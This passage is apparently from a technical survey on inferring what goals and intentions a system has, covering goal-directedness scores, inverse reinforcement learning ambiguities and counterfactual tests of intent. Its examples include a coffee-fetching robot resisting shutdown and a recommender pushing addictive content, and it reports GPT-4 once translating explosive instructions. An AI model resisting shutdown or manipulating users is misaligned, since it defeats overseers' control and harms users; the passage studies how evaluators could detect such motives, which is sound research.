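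The figures for the unknown goal are lower bounds. The best score over a class of utility functions is at least as high as the score of any member, so with one goal square it should be at least 37.8, provided the network can represent that goal. The search found only 34.3. It improves the utility function in small steps and can stop at a local peak, where every small change makes the prediction worse but a very different function would make it better. A low score therefore doesn't show that no goal fits. Adding a target could also lower the reported score, because the larger search is harder.

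### Means that score at least as high as ends

Suppose the mouse wants the cheese only to end its hunger. The evaluator might hope that "end the hunger" would score higher than "get the cheese", but a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues rules this out in many cases. Let T be the final target and M a set of intermediate variables. M screens off the decision from T if, once we know M, learning the decision tells us nothing more about T. In that case:

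MEG_T ≤ MEG_M

The proof turns any utility function on the target into an equally good one on the intermediates:

1. Take any utility function U_T on the target.
2. Give each value m of the intermediates the average utility that it leads to: U_M(m) = Σ_t P(t | m) × U_T(t).
3. Because M screens off the decision, P(t | m) is the same for every policy. Each policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_M as under U_T.
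4. The two functions then have the same most random policy for each level of success, so they make the same predictions and get the same score.
5. Every score that T can achieve, M can achieve too, so the best score for M is at least as high.

For example, suppose a mouse that gets the cheese has a 90% chance of ending the day full, and a mouse that misses it has a 20% chance, because it may find other food. If being full is worth 1 and being hungry is worth 0, getting the cheese is worth 0.9 and missing it is worth 0.2. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 on either set of numbers.

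The intermediates can also score strictly higher. If one side has cheese and the other has equally filling grain, and the mouse always takes the cheese, hunger scores 0 and the kind of food scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate goals pseudo-terminal, because an evaluator can't distinguish them by score from goals the system has for their own sake. One benefit is that the evaluator doesn't have to follow an action's consequences indefinitely. If a system has a goal about next week, it will score at least as high for the state of the world tomorrow, provided that the evaluator includes everything through which its actions affect next week. But the evaluator can never tell from ranking the scores that the mouse wants the cheese only as a means.

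The screening-off condition is essential. The score is 0.69 when the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, but 0 when the only target is the mouse's final position, because the mouse goes left half the time. The final position doesn't screen off the mouse's decision from whether it gets the cheese, since that also depends on where the cheese was. With the positions of both the mouse and the cheese as targets, the condition holds and the score is 0.69 again.

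### Opposite goals and the system's own actions

MEG scores a mouse that always avoids the cheese as highly as one that always goes to it, because multiplying a utility function by −1 counts as rescaling. For a single stated goal, the evaluator can fix this by making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

This remedy doesn't help with target variables. The set of all utility functions contains the opposite of each one, so the search can always find a version with a positive sign. A high score for the target "cheese" shows that cheese matters to the prediction, but the evaluator has to inspect the best-fitting utility function to see whether the mouse appears to want it or avoid it. A negative score for a stated goal doesn't prove aversion either. A mouse that has learned to associate the smell with the wrong side will miss the cheese every time while trying to find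 it.

A second problem is that any deterministic policy can get the highest possible score if the utility function can depend on both what the system observes and what it does. For example, a washing machine always follows its programme. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the programme prescribes at each step and 0 to anything else, the machine's policy is the only optimal one, so it gets the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

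Their main remedy is to leave the actions out of the targets, which is easy to do, but other variables often record the actions anyway. In CliffWorld, the utility functions apply to squares, and apart from the effect of the wind, an agent's next square reveals which way it moved. A guard robot on a fixed patrol would still score highly for being in each place at the right time. Leaving out the actions can also hide a real goal. If a program aims to write a good sonnet, its actions are the text it outputs, and the evaluator should look at that text.

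### Penalising complicated goals

Another remedy is to penalise goals for their complexity. The washing machine's supposed goal is as long as its programme. "Win at Go" is a short description, even when the system that plays Go is a neural network with an enormous list of weights. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use this contrast to compare two ways of describing a system. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for achieving it. Their method has five steps:

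1. Give each device and each goal a prior weight. In the most general version this is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its shortest description in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.
2. For each goal, assume that the system takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Average the results over all values of ε from 0 to 1.
3. Calculate the probability that each device gives to the observed behaviour, and take the weighted average. Call it M_d.
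4. Do the same for the agents, and call the result M_g.
5. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The devices reacted only to their last move and to whatever was in the cell ahead. The numbers below are the negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so the description with the lower number predicts the behaviour better:

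| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight run favours an agent by nearly 1,000 to 1, and even the slow route to the blue balloon is easier to explain with a goal. For the triangle that switched balloons, Orseau and colleagues had to allow occasional changes of goal. Without those changes, the agent explanation scored 92.1, and the device explanation would have been favoured.

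Someone who saw the triangle turn at each wall might say it wants to avoid walls. The method could not have found that goal, because its list of possible goals included only the balloons. The four goals also had equal weights, so these trials tested whether the method could tell agents from devices, but not how well a length penalty distinguishes between variants of a goal.

Suppose "the cheese" takes 20 bits to describe and "the cheese before noon" takes 30. The penalty then favors the simpler goal by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If every trial takes place in the morning and the mouse always goes to the cheese, both goals fit its behavior equally well, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 and the penalty breaks the tie. For the mouse that tosses a coin in the afternoon, the narrower goal gains about 0.22 nats per trial and overtakes the simpler one after about 32 trials.

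But consistent behavior eventually outweighs a fixed penalty on description length, because the evidence adds up with each run. In CliffWorld with four goal squares, the best-fitting goal gains 16.5 nats, or about 24 bits, over the real goal per run. Even if its description were 100 bits longer, it would be ahead after five runs.

A description's length also depends on its language. "Something yellow" is short in a language with words for colours, but may be long in one that has only words for kinds of food. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but this amount can be arbitrarily large.

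If the penalty ignores computing time, a device's description can include a planning program, so the penalty for describing an agent as a device is never much larger than the penalty for describing it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues consider a penalty that also counts the device's computing time. That penalty still doesn't count the agents' planning time, though, so everything may now look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty on goals, to 2^(−2ℓ). The evaluator would have to justify the size of that correction.

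The method also sometimes fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. In a maze with only two moves, the behavior of a mouse that avoids the cheese in all ten trials has a probability of 1/11 under the goal of getting the cheese, the same as the behavior of a mouse that always finds it. This is because the average over ε includes agents that nearly always choose the worse action. Restricting ε to values below one half would solve the problem in this maze.

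Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity helps much less if we don't know how the system plans. They treat a policy as the result of applying a planner, which may be irrational, to a reward function. A mouse that wants the cheese and plans well behaves identically to a mouse that wants to avoid the cheese but always does the opposite of what would serve its goal. The second mouse's description is about as short, because it just reverses both the goal and the planner.

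As with the washing machine, a reward for doing whatever the system does can reproduce any deterministic policy when paired with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable language, this pair is among the simplest that reproduce the policy. Any planner and reward that generate the policy also specify it, so a short program can convert them into this pair.

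Orseau and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fixing the planner in advance and not counting its complexity. That may be reasonable for software whose design we know. But people make systematic mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring their goals requires extra assumptions about what counts as rational, which behaviour alone can't supply.

### Which reward functions the same behaviour leaves tied

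Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and most of its theorems assume that we know how the system plans. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved exactly which reward functions an evaluator cannot tell apart, even with unlimited data from one environment. If the system is noisily rational, as MEG assumes, three changes to its rewards do not affect its behaviour.

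The best known is potential shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a mouse has to go through a corridor to reach the cheese, which is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 0.5 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. The mouse now gets 0.45 for entering the corridor and 0.5 for reaching the cheese. Its discounted total is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as before. If it turns back instead, it loses 0.5 one step later, which is discounted to 0.45 and cancels the reward for entering. The new rewards make it look as if the mouse likes the corridor for its own sake, but they don't change how its options compare.

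The second change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a lever gives cheese half the time and grain half the time. A mouse that values cheese at 1 and grain at 0 has the same reason to press it as a mouse with the opposite values, or one that values each at 0.5. Finally, we can freely change the rewards for anything the system can never reach.

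If the system always acts optimally, even more reward functions are tied, because we can infer only which actions are best from its choices. With a noisy system, we can also infer how much better those actions are from how often it makes mistakes.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits a policy π, when rewards depend only on the state, the action and the time:

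r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) − γ × E[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s)

The evaluator can choose any number ν for each state at each time, except that ν must be 0 at the end. Setting every ν to 0 leaves r = log π, a reward for acting as the system already acts, so the washing machine's supposed goal is always among the solutions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that tied reward functions generate identical data, so the problem is not the fault of any particular method. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

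These ties are harmless if we only want to compute the best policy for the same environment, but they can matter a great deal in a new one. If cheese is worth −17 and grain is worth 18, the lever's average reward is still 0.5 when the two are equally likely. If the lever starts giving cheese 60% of the time, the average falls to −3, while for the mouse that values only cheese it rises to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any expected reward we choose, some reward function gives the action that expected reward there and still fits all the old data. Their theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the result of an action as well as on the action itself.

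Other kinds of data can be less ambiguous. Suppose a judge compares every pair of possible stretches of behaviour and sometimes makes mistakes, more often when their values are close. With unlimited comparisons, this data determines the rewards for everything that is possible. A mouse can't supply such comparisons, but a person or a language model might.

### What further environments can settle

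Suppose the mouse's choices show that pressing the lever is worth 0.5 when cheese and grain are equally likely and 0.8 when cheese comes up 80% of the time. The only values that fit both results are 1 for cheese and 0 for grain.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows when, in general, two environments are enough to determine a reward that depends on state and action, up to a constant that never affects behaviour. With |S| states, each environment leaves |S| numbers free, or 2|S| in total. Since the reward is the same in both environments, each combination of state and action gives an equation that those numbers must satisfy. The equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when a matrix built from the two environments has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that it contains that many independent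 constraints.

No number of environments is enough to identify the goal if the state includes something that changes entirely on its own, such as the weather. A mouse that likes rain acts like one that dislikes it if neither can affect the rain. Rolland and colleagues point out that we may not need to settle such questions, and give a condition under which a reward function learned in two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third.

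Restricting the possible rewards can also help. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is easier to identify if it must be a weighted sum of a few chosen features. Another option is to consider only rewards that ignore actions, as MacDermott and colleagues do with their targets. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the exact conditions under which such a reward can explain the behaviour, and under which only one can, up to a constant. Either restriction can rule out the system's real goal.

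The rank condition assumes that the evaluator knows each policy perfectly, and it can fail badly otherwise. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which a system is rewarded for being in one of two states. In the first environment its actions have no effect, and in the second they have only a tiny one. The rank condition holds, but the opposite reward fits the behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, a policy based on that reward does very badly.

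Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by the angles between the sets of reward changes that each leaves undetected. If the environments are different enough, a reward function that nearly fits both will work in any other environment with the same states and actions. A reward function learned from a single environment can be relied on only when that environment changes slightly.

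The choice of environments matters as well as the number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first works in both, but even unlimited feedback in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failure in the first. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses each new environment by how much it should reveal about parts of the reward that earlier ones left uncertain. It also proves a guarantee for unseen environments, which depends on how much those environments involve parts of the reward that the training environments didn't cover.

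The demonstrators don't have to be close to optimal if they are varied enough. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) show this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assuming that we know how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. Each new demonstrator then either shrinks the set of possible reward functions or leaves it unchanged, and the paper gives the exact condition for the set to shrink.

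All of these results rely on knowing something about how well the system plans. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, without this knowledge, observing the system in more environments may not help. In every maze we could build, the mouse that wants to avoid cheese but always chooses the wrong action would behave just like the mouse that wants cheese.

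## Testing what an action was for by holding its effects fixed

Feeding a mouse beforehand can show whether it wants cheese only to end its hunger, which scores can't show. If the full mouse ignores the cheese, it wanted the cheese only for that reason. If it still runs to the cheese, it has some other reason to want it.

The general method is to remove an action's influence over one of its effects and see whether the agent still acts. *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) quotes two remarks that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought would contradict an intention to do P for the sake of Q: that Q "won't happen, even if you do P", and that "it will happen whether you do P or not". So an experimenter can block the effect (for example, by sealing the cheese under glass) or guarantee it (by providing a meal beforehand).

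The experimenter has to be exact about what the trial guarantees. If the mouse has eaten a little grain and still runs to the cheese, it may want cheese in particular or as much food as it can get. The trial can't distinguish between these goals because the grain guaranteed only that the mouse would get some food.

### A definition based on guaranteed effects

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn the test into a definition. They describe an agent by the causal models it thinks possible, the probability it gives to each, and a utility function over complete outcomes, and they assume that it maximises expected utility. An agent performs an action intentionally if it has an alternative and no alternative is better.

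Whether the agent also intended a particular effect depends on a comparison with other actions. Let a be the action, and let REF(a), the reference set, contain the alternatives to compare it with. The agent intends to affect the variables O by doing a if O is all or part of some set O′ that meets two conditions:

1. If the variables in O′ were certain to take the values they would have under a, some alternative would be at least as good as a. In symbols, with EU for expected utility:

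   EU(a) ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of EU(a′, with O′ as it would be under a)

2. O′ is minimal, which means that no smaller part of it meets the first condition.

Once O′ is certain, the agent has no further reason to choose a. The second condition excludes side effects, which could otherwise be added to any set that already met the first.

The agent intends to bring about a particular value of O if it intends to affect O, a could produce that value, and no other value that a could produce has a higher expected utility. For example, a surgeon performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die of lung cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon operated to affect whether the patient lived, and survival was the best possible result, so by the last requirement the surgeon intended survival and not the death. The same requirement implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends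 to win the jackpot, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" would be a better word.

### Two deaths and one bomb

In their main example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's is worth 0, and going to jail is worth −200. Suppose Louis thinks the bomb is certain to kill both of them and carries a 10% risk of jail. Planting it then has an expected value of 100 − (0.1 × 200) = 80.

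The table shows what *not* planting the bomb would be worth if some of the deaths were certain anyway. In the last column, Louis instead values each death at 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80.

| Deaths that would happen anyway | Rufus 100, Sibella 0 | Rufus 50, Sibella 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus only | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella only | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

With the first preferences, the bomb would be pointless if Rufus were certain to die anyway, but not if only Sibella were. It would also be pointless if both deaths were certain, but that pair isn't minimal, because Rufus's death is enough by itself. Louis therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

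With the second preferences, guaranteeing only one of the deaths would not stop Louis from planting the bomb. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella. A simpler test that fixed one effect at a time would therefore imply that he intends neither death. The definition allows sets of variables, and the smallest sufficient set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

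Suppose the modeller replaces the two variables with one, "both die", and goes back to the first preferences. "Yes" is worth 100 because Rufus is dead, and "no" is worth 0 because it happens in this model only if the bomb does not go off. If "yes" were certain anyway, not planting the bomb would be worth 100, which is more than 80. The set has only one member, so it is minimal, and "yes" is the only value that planting the bomb can produce. In this model, Louis therefore intends that both die, although Sibella's death is still worth nothing to him.

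"Both die" is a narrower goal than "Rufus dies" because it adds a condition. The evidence against Louis having the narrower goal was that he would have been satisfied if Rufus had died alone, but the new model doesn't include that outcome.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence on variables in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander diverts it onto a side track that loops back to the main one. On the side track it hits a man, which stops it. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the bystander intends the hit but not the death. This is because the trolley would stop without anyone pulling the lever if the hit were guaranteed, but not if only the death were. If one variable covers both, the bystander intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable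 is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. By that standard, "both die" would suit Louis only if he couldn't imagine the bomb sparing Sibella.

Adding a variable can also add an intention. Suppose studying for an exam lowers a student's utility by 1, good grades raise it by 10, and the job they will get her raises it by another 10. She would stop studying if the grades were guaranteed, because the job follows from them, but if only the job were guaranteed she would keep studying for the grades. No minimal set contains the job, so on this definition she doesn't intend to get it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades bring, which separates the grades as a means from the feeling as an end. The feeling and the job then form a minimal set, so she does intend to get the job.

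### Why this action rather than another?

The result also depends on the reference set. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a man can choose between two jobs. Each pays $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and working costs him 1. The first job would impress his girlfriend (worth 3), and the second would please his parents (worth 2). He takes the first, which is worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. The table shows what each alternative would be worth if some effects of the first job were certain anyway:

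| Certain anyway | No job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 |
| The money | 5 | 6 |
| Impressing his girlfriend | 3 | 9 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If the only alternative in the reference set is having no job, both effects are needed to match 7, so he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is the second job, which would have paid the same, impressing her is enough to match 7 and the money is not, so he intends only to impress her.

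Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced the reference set to avoid a problem, though it may look like a loophole. Suppose a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally picks a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. Under their definition, if the reference set includes the other programme, he intends to support only the schools. If it contains only "do nothing", he intends to support both, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the right answer. But "only the schools" is a good answer to why he chose this programme over the other one. Hal Ashton, who proposes a different definition in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), counts the reference set as an important difference between his definition and theirs.

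It is often natural to compare an action with doing nothing, but that comparison can hide a motive. Suppose somebody saves one person instead of two others because saving the two would ruin his new shoes. He intends only to save a life when his action is compared with doing nothing, but he also intends to keep his shoes clean when it is compared with saving the two. An evaluator should therefore report the intention along with the alternative used to identify it.

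### Intentions that hold only in some circumstances

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the idea of guaranteed effects but drops the 2018 definition's requirement that an intended result be the best one possible. Its counterexample is a recommender system that earns a reward whenever a user watches something. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the highest reward, though the system can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only in those cases, so it doesn't intend the ordinary viewing that explains its choices.

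Ward and colleagues instead define what it means to cause an outcome intentionally in a particular setting, where a setting is a full specification of the background conditions. They hold each effect fixed in some settings and leave it free in the rest. Both the set of effects and the set of settings in which each one is held fixed must be minimal.

Suppose a mouse runs to the cheese every day, even though it knows the experimenter will give it the cheese on Sundays whatever it does. Guaranteeing the cheese on the other six days as well would remove the mouse's reason to run, so the minimal set contains only those six days. The mouse therefore obtains the cheese intentionally from Monday to Saturday but not on Sunday. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in the agent's own causal model, its decision actually causes that outcome.

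The result still depends on the reference set. In a simpler version of the example, without sleeping users, the recommender does equally well by showing addictive content and by showing what each user likes. If showing what each user likes is the only alternative in the reference set, no effects need to be held fixed to make it as good as showing addictive content. The minimal set is empty, so the recommender intends nothing by choosing the addictive content.

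The causal model has to be the agent's own because the agent may not know that two descriptions fit the same thing. In a well-known example, a man on his way to kill his uncle is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the man's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are two people, so he didn't intend to kill either by running over the pedestrian.

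Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that fetches coffee must acquire beans, work the espresso machine, and resist being switched off before it finishes. It intends each of these steps, since it would skip any step that was certain to happen anyway. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend to affect a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its utility.

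An evaluator can test whether a system pursues something only as a means to an end by guaranteeing the end and checking whether the system still pursues the means. For example, a robot that fetches coffee might resist being switched off. If coffee were certain to arrive some other way, a robot that wanted only coffee would stop resisting. If it kept resisting, it would have some other reason to stay on.

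### From utilities to behaviour

These definitions require the agent's utility function, which is usually what the evaluator is trying to find. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that uses only behaviour. They treat a system as a map from interventions to policies. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that, when fixed, make the system change its policy.

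Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree under two assumptions. The system must choose an optimal policy under every intervention, and it must depart from the alternative policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. A mouse that keeps running out of habit, even when it will get the cheese anyway, breaks the second assumption, and the test would wrongly suggest that it had never been after the cheese. The test can also err in the other direction, because any system that adapts to an intervention can pass. A thermostat can pass, for example, because it switches off its heater when somebody warms the room another way. They accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that are better modelled as rational agents.

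They tried the test in a few conversations with GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Because the conversations were few and newer models have long surpassed GPT-4, the results now matter mainly as examples of what can go right and wrong.

In the clearest example, researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 worked first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana". The apple case serves as a control, showing that GPT-4 didn't stop after "banana" merely because the user had named a fruit.

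Another conversation is harder to interpret. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help. But an ambulance on its way also implied that somebody had made the call and that a professional would soon take over. GPT-4's first reply could have been aimed at any of these three outcomes. The researchers could have separated them by, for example, telling GPT-4 that a doctor was at the door but nobody had called an ambulance.

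In the last example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. On a naive reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the sentence may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a language model that something has happened changes the text it responds to as well as fixing the outcome, so a fair test needs a control that mentions the same subject without guaranteeing the outcome.

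### The smoker and structural final models

Smoking gives pleasure and deposits tar in the lungs. Most smokers know about both effects but smoke only for the pleasure. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, propose a way to establish this by experiment without assuming that smokers maximise utility or are rational.

They call their tool a structural final model. It joins two copies of a causal model that share the same background conditions:

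1. The first copy shows what would happen if the agent left the system alone.
2. The second shows what happens when the agent acts. A rule f sets the action according to the value that the goal variable has in the first copy.

In symbols, the agent's intervention is do⋆(X⋆ = f(Y)), where X is the action, Y is one of its effects, and the star marks the second copy. For example, someone who heats a room to keep it warm turns on the heater if the room would otherwise be cold.

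Such an agent can leave traces in the data. In Compagno and Zennaro's simulation, the weather and the heater are independent until the agent intervenes, after which the heater is on only in bad weather. An investigator who trusts the causal model can take this unexpected link as a sign of an agent, though it could also mean that the model is missing an arrow. Compagno and Zennaro don't require the agent's rule to be optimal, and the simulated agent sometimes fails. If the heater would have come on by itself in bad weather, the agent finds that the room would be warm anyway, sets the heater to "off", and ends up with a cold room.

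To find out what an action is for, they intervene on its effects one at a time. Their simulated smoker smokes when pleasure in the first copy is above 1, which by their equations happens about 60% of the time. Setting lung damage to zero doesn't change how much the smoker smokes, but setting pleasure to zero stops the smoking. They conclude that the smoking depends on pleasure and not on damage.

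They prove a general result for simple forks, in which one action has several effects and none of the effects causes another. An investigator can identify the effect that the agent's rule depends on by intervening on each effect in turn. The agent will behave differently for at least two values of that effect, and changing the other effects will not alter its behaviour. The investigator may have to try several values. This smoker abstains whether pleasure is at 0 or at 0.5, so comparing those two levels would not show whether the smoker's rule depends on pleasure.

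The result rests on several assumptions:

- The investigator has the right causal model, with no hidden common causes, and already knows that an agent is setting the action.
- The agent also knows the causal structure. A smoker who doesn't know that his cigarettes are free of tar will smoke as before, whatever he wants.
- Background conditions stay the same while the agent acts.
- The agent controls one variable, by a fixed rule that depends on one effect.

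Compagno and Zennaro say that if an agent has mistaken or incomplete knowledge, the model would have to include what the agent believes. They cite Halpern and Friedenberg's *Intents in Actions* (2025), presented at a conference on AI and law.

The last assumption excludes many real smokers, who weigh pleasure against damage. Removing the damage would probably make them smoke more, so an investigator who looked only for a change in behavior would conclude that they smoke partly for the lung damage. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition avoids this mistake. Suppose the pleasure is worth 5 and the damage −2, so smoking is worth 3. If a smoker would get the pleasure whether or not he smoked, not smoking would be worth 5, which is more than 3, so he intends the pleasure. He doesn't intend the damage, because if he would suffer it either way, not smoking would be worth −2 and smoking would still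 be better.

The simulated smoker's choice depends on pleasure, but even that doesn't show that he smokes for the sake of pleasure. If the experimenters held pleasure at 2, he would smoke every time, because his rule is to smoke when pleasure is high. Somebody who smoked *for* pleasure would have no reason to smoke if the same pleasure were certain without it. An investigator should therefore test both of Anscombe's conditions. Someone who acts only for the sake of an effect should stop when the effect is impossible and also when it is guaranteed.

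Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge other limits. Testing every combination of effects soon becomes impractical, since ten effects have 1,024 combinations. They leave for future work the question of when observation alone could identify an intention. An agent can also escape detection by setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway, as when someone lowers an arm at the speed it would have fallen. As Compagno notes in the earlier paper, a final model can't establish that something is an action, since an investigator could also use one to describe a thermostat.

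### Effects that cannot be separated

The pleasure of smoking usually comes with tar, but a cigarette without tar is possible. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton considers effects that are harder to separate. The owner of an aeroplane blows it up in flight to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. The payout is worth 100 to him, the deaths have some negative value, and the day's shopping he gives up is worth 1. He would go shopping if the payout were certain without the bomb, so he intends the payout. Similar reasoning shows that he doesn't intend the deaths.

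This calculation needs a utility for a payout without an explosion, an outcome that is impossible in Ashton's model. Ashton asks whether the owner should get the 100 in that case, and the answer can reverse the result. If the modeller assigns the outcome 0 because it can't happen, a guaranteed payout no longer gives the owner a reason to go shopping. A guaranteed explosion still does, because the payout it brings is worth 100. On the 2018 definition, he now intends the explosion but not the payout.

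The law can hold the owner responsible without settling what he wanted, through the idea of oblique intent, which covers foreseen side effects. In Ashton's adaptation, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds some threshold, given either the action or the success of the agent's plan. The owner's bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, but if he gets his payout, the passengers are certainly dead, so he obliquely intends their deaths. To apply this rule, an evaluator needs to know what the agent directly intended but doesn't need to assign the side effect a utility. The rule is so broad that, as Ashton observes, the owner also obliquely intends not to go shopping.

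Other pairs of effects, such as bringing a room to 20 °C and bringing it to 68 °F, can't occur separately even in principle, so Compagno and Zennaro's method can't identify which of the two a heating system is for. If the modeller links the two scales with a constraint, the tests based on guaranteed effects give the same result for both.

A modeller who uses arrows instead can get different verdicts about the same heating system, depending only on which way the arrows run. Suppose the system gets utility from 20 °C. If the arrows run from the heater to Celsius and then to Fahrenheit, fixing the Fahrenheit reading at 68 doesn't change the Celsius reading, so the system doesn't intend 68 °F. If they run from the heater to Fahrenheit and then to Celsius, fixing the Fahrenheit reading at 68 also produces 20 °C, so the system intends 68 °F as a means.

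An evaluator who relies on these tests should therefore treat the two temperatures as one effect, even if Khaitovich and Özgün are right that an agent can intend one of two equivalent outcomes without intending the other.

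## Building situations in which two candidate goals recommend different actions

A conflict trial is a test situation in which two candidate goals recommend different actions. For example, an experimenter can put white cheese at one end of the maze and a yellow ball at the other. A mouse after cheese should then go one way, and a mouse after something yellow should go the other. No experiment can separate a goal of 20 °C from a goal of 68 °F, because they are the same temperature.

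Suppose that in an ordinary trial the mouse chooses between yellow cheese and a white ball, and in a conflict trial between white cheese and a yellow ball. The experimenter varies the sides at random. Unknown to the experimenter, the mouse goes to whatever is yellow with probability 0.8. If a fraction c of the trials are conflict trials, it reaches the cheese with probability:

0.8 × (1 − c) + 0.2 × c = 0.8 − 0.6c

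When one of two options achieves a goal and the other doesn't, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) depends only on p, the probability that the system achieves the goal:

MEG = log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

For "something yellow", p is 0.8 and the score is 0.193 however many conflict trials there are. The score for "the cheese" changes:

| Conflict trials | Mouse reaches the cheese | Score for "yellow" | Score for "cheese" | Trials needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
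|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.193 | 0.193 | No number is enough |
| 2% | 79% | 0.193 | 0.177 | 185 |
| 10% | 74% | 0.193 | 0.120 | 41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.193 | 0 | 16 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.193 | 0.193 | No number is enough |

On average, each trial adds the difference between the two scores to the log odds in favour of "yellow", so the number of trials needed is log 20, or about 3.00, divided by that difference. With 10% conflict trials this is 3.00 / (0.193 − 0.120) ≈ 41, and with 50% it is 3.00 / 0.193 ≈ 16.

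If every trial is a conflict trial, the two goals' scores tie again. The mouse now misses the cheese four times in five, and the unsigned score counts avoidance as pursuit. A signed score breaks the tie by giving "cheese" −0.193. Including ordinary trials also helps, because a mouse that actually disliked cheese would choose the white ball in them.

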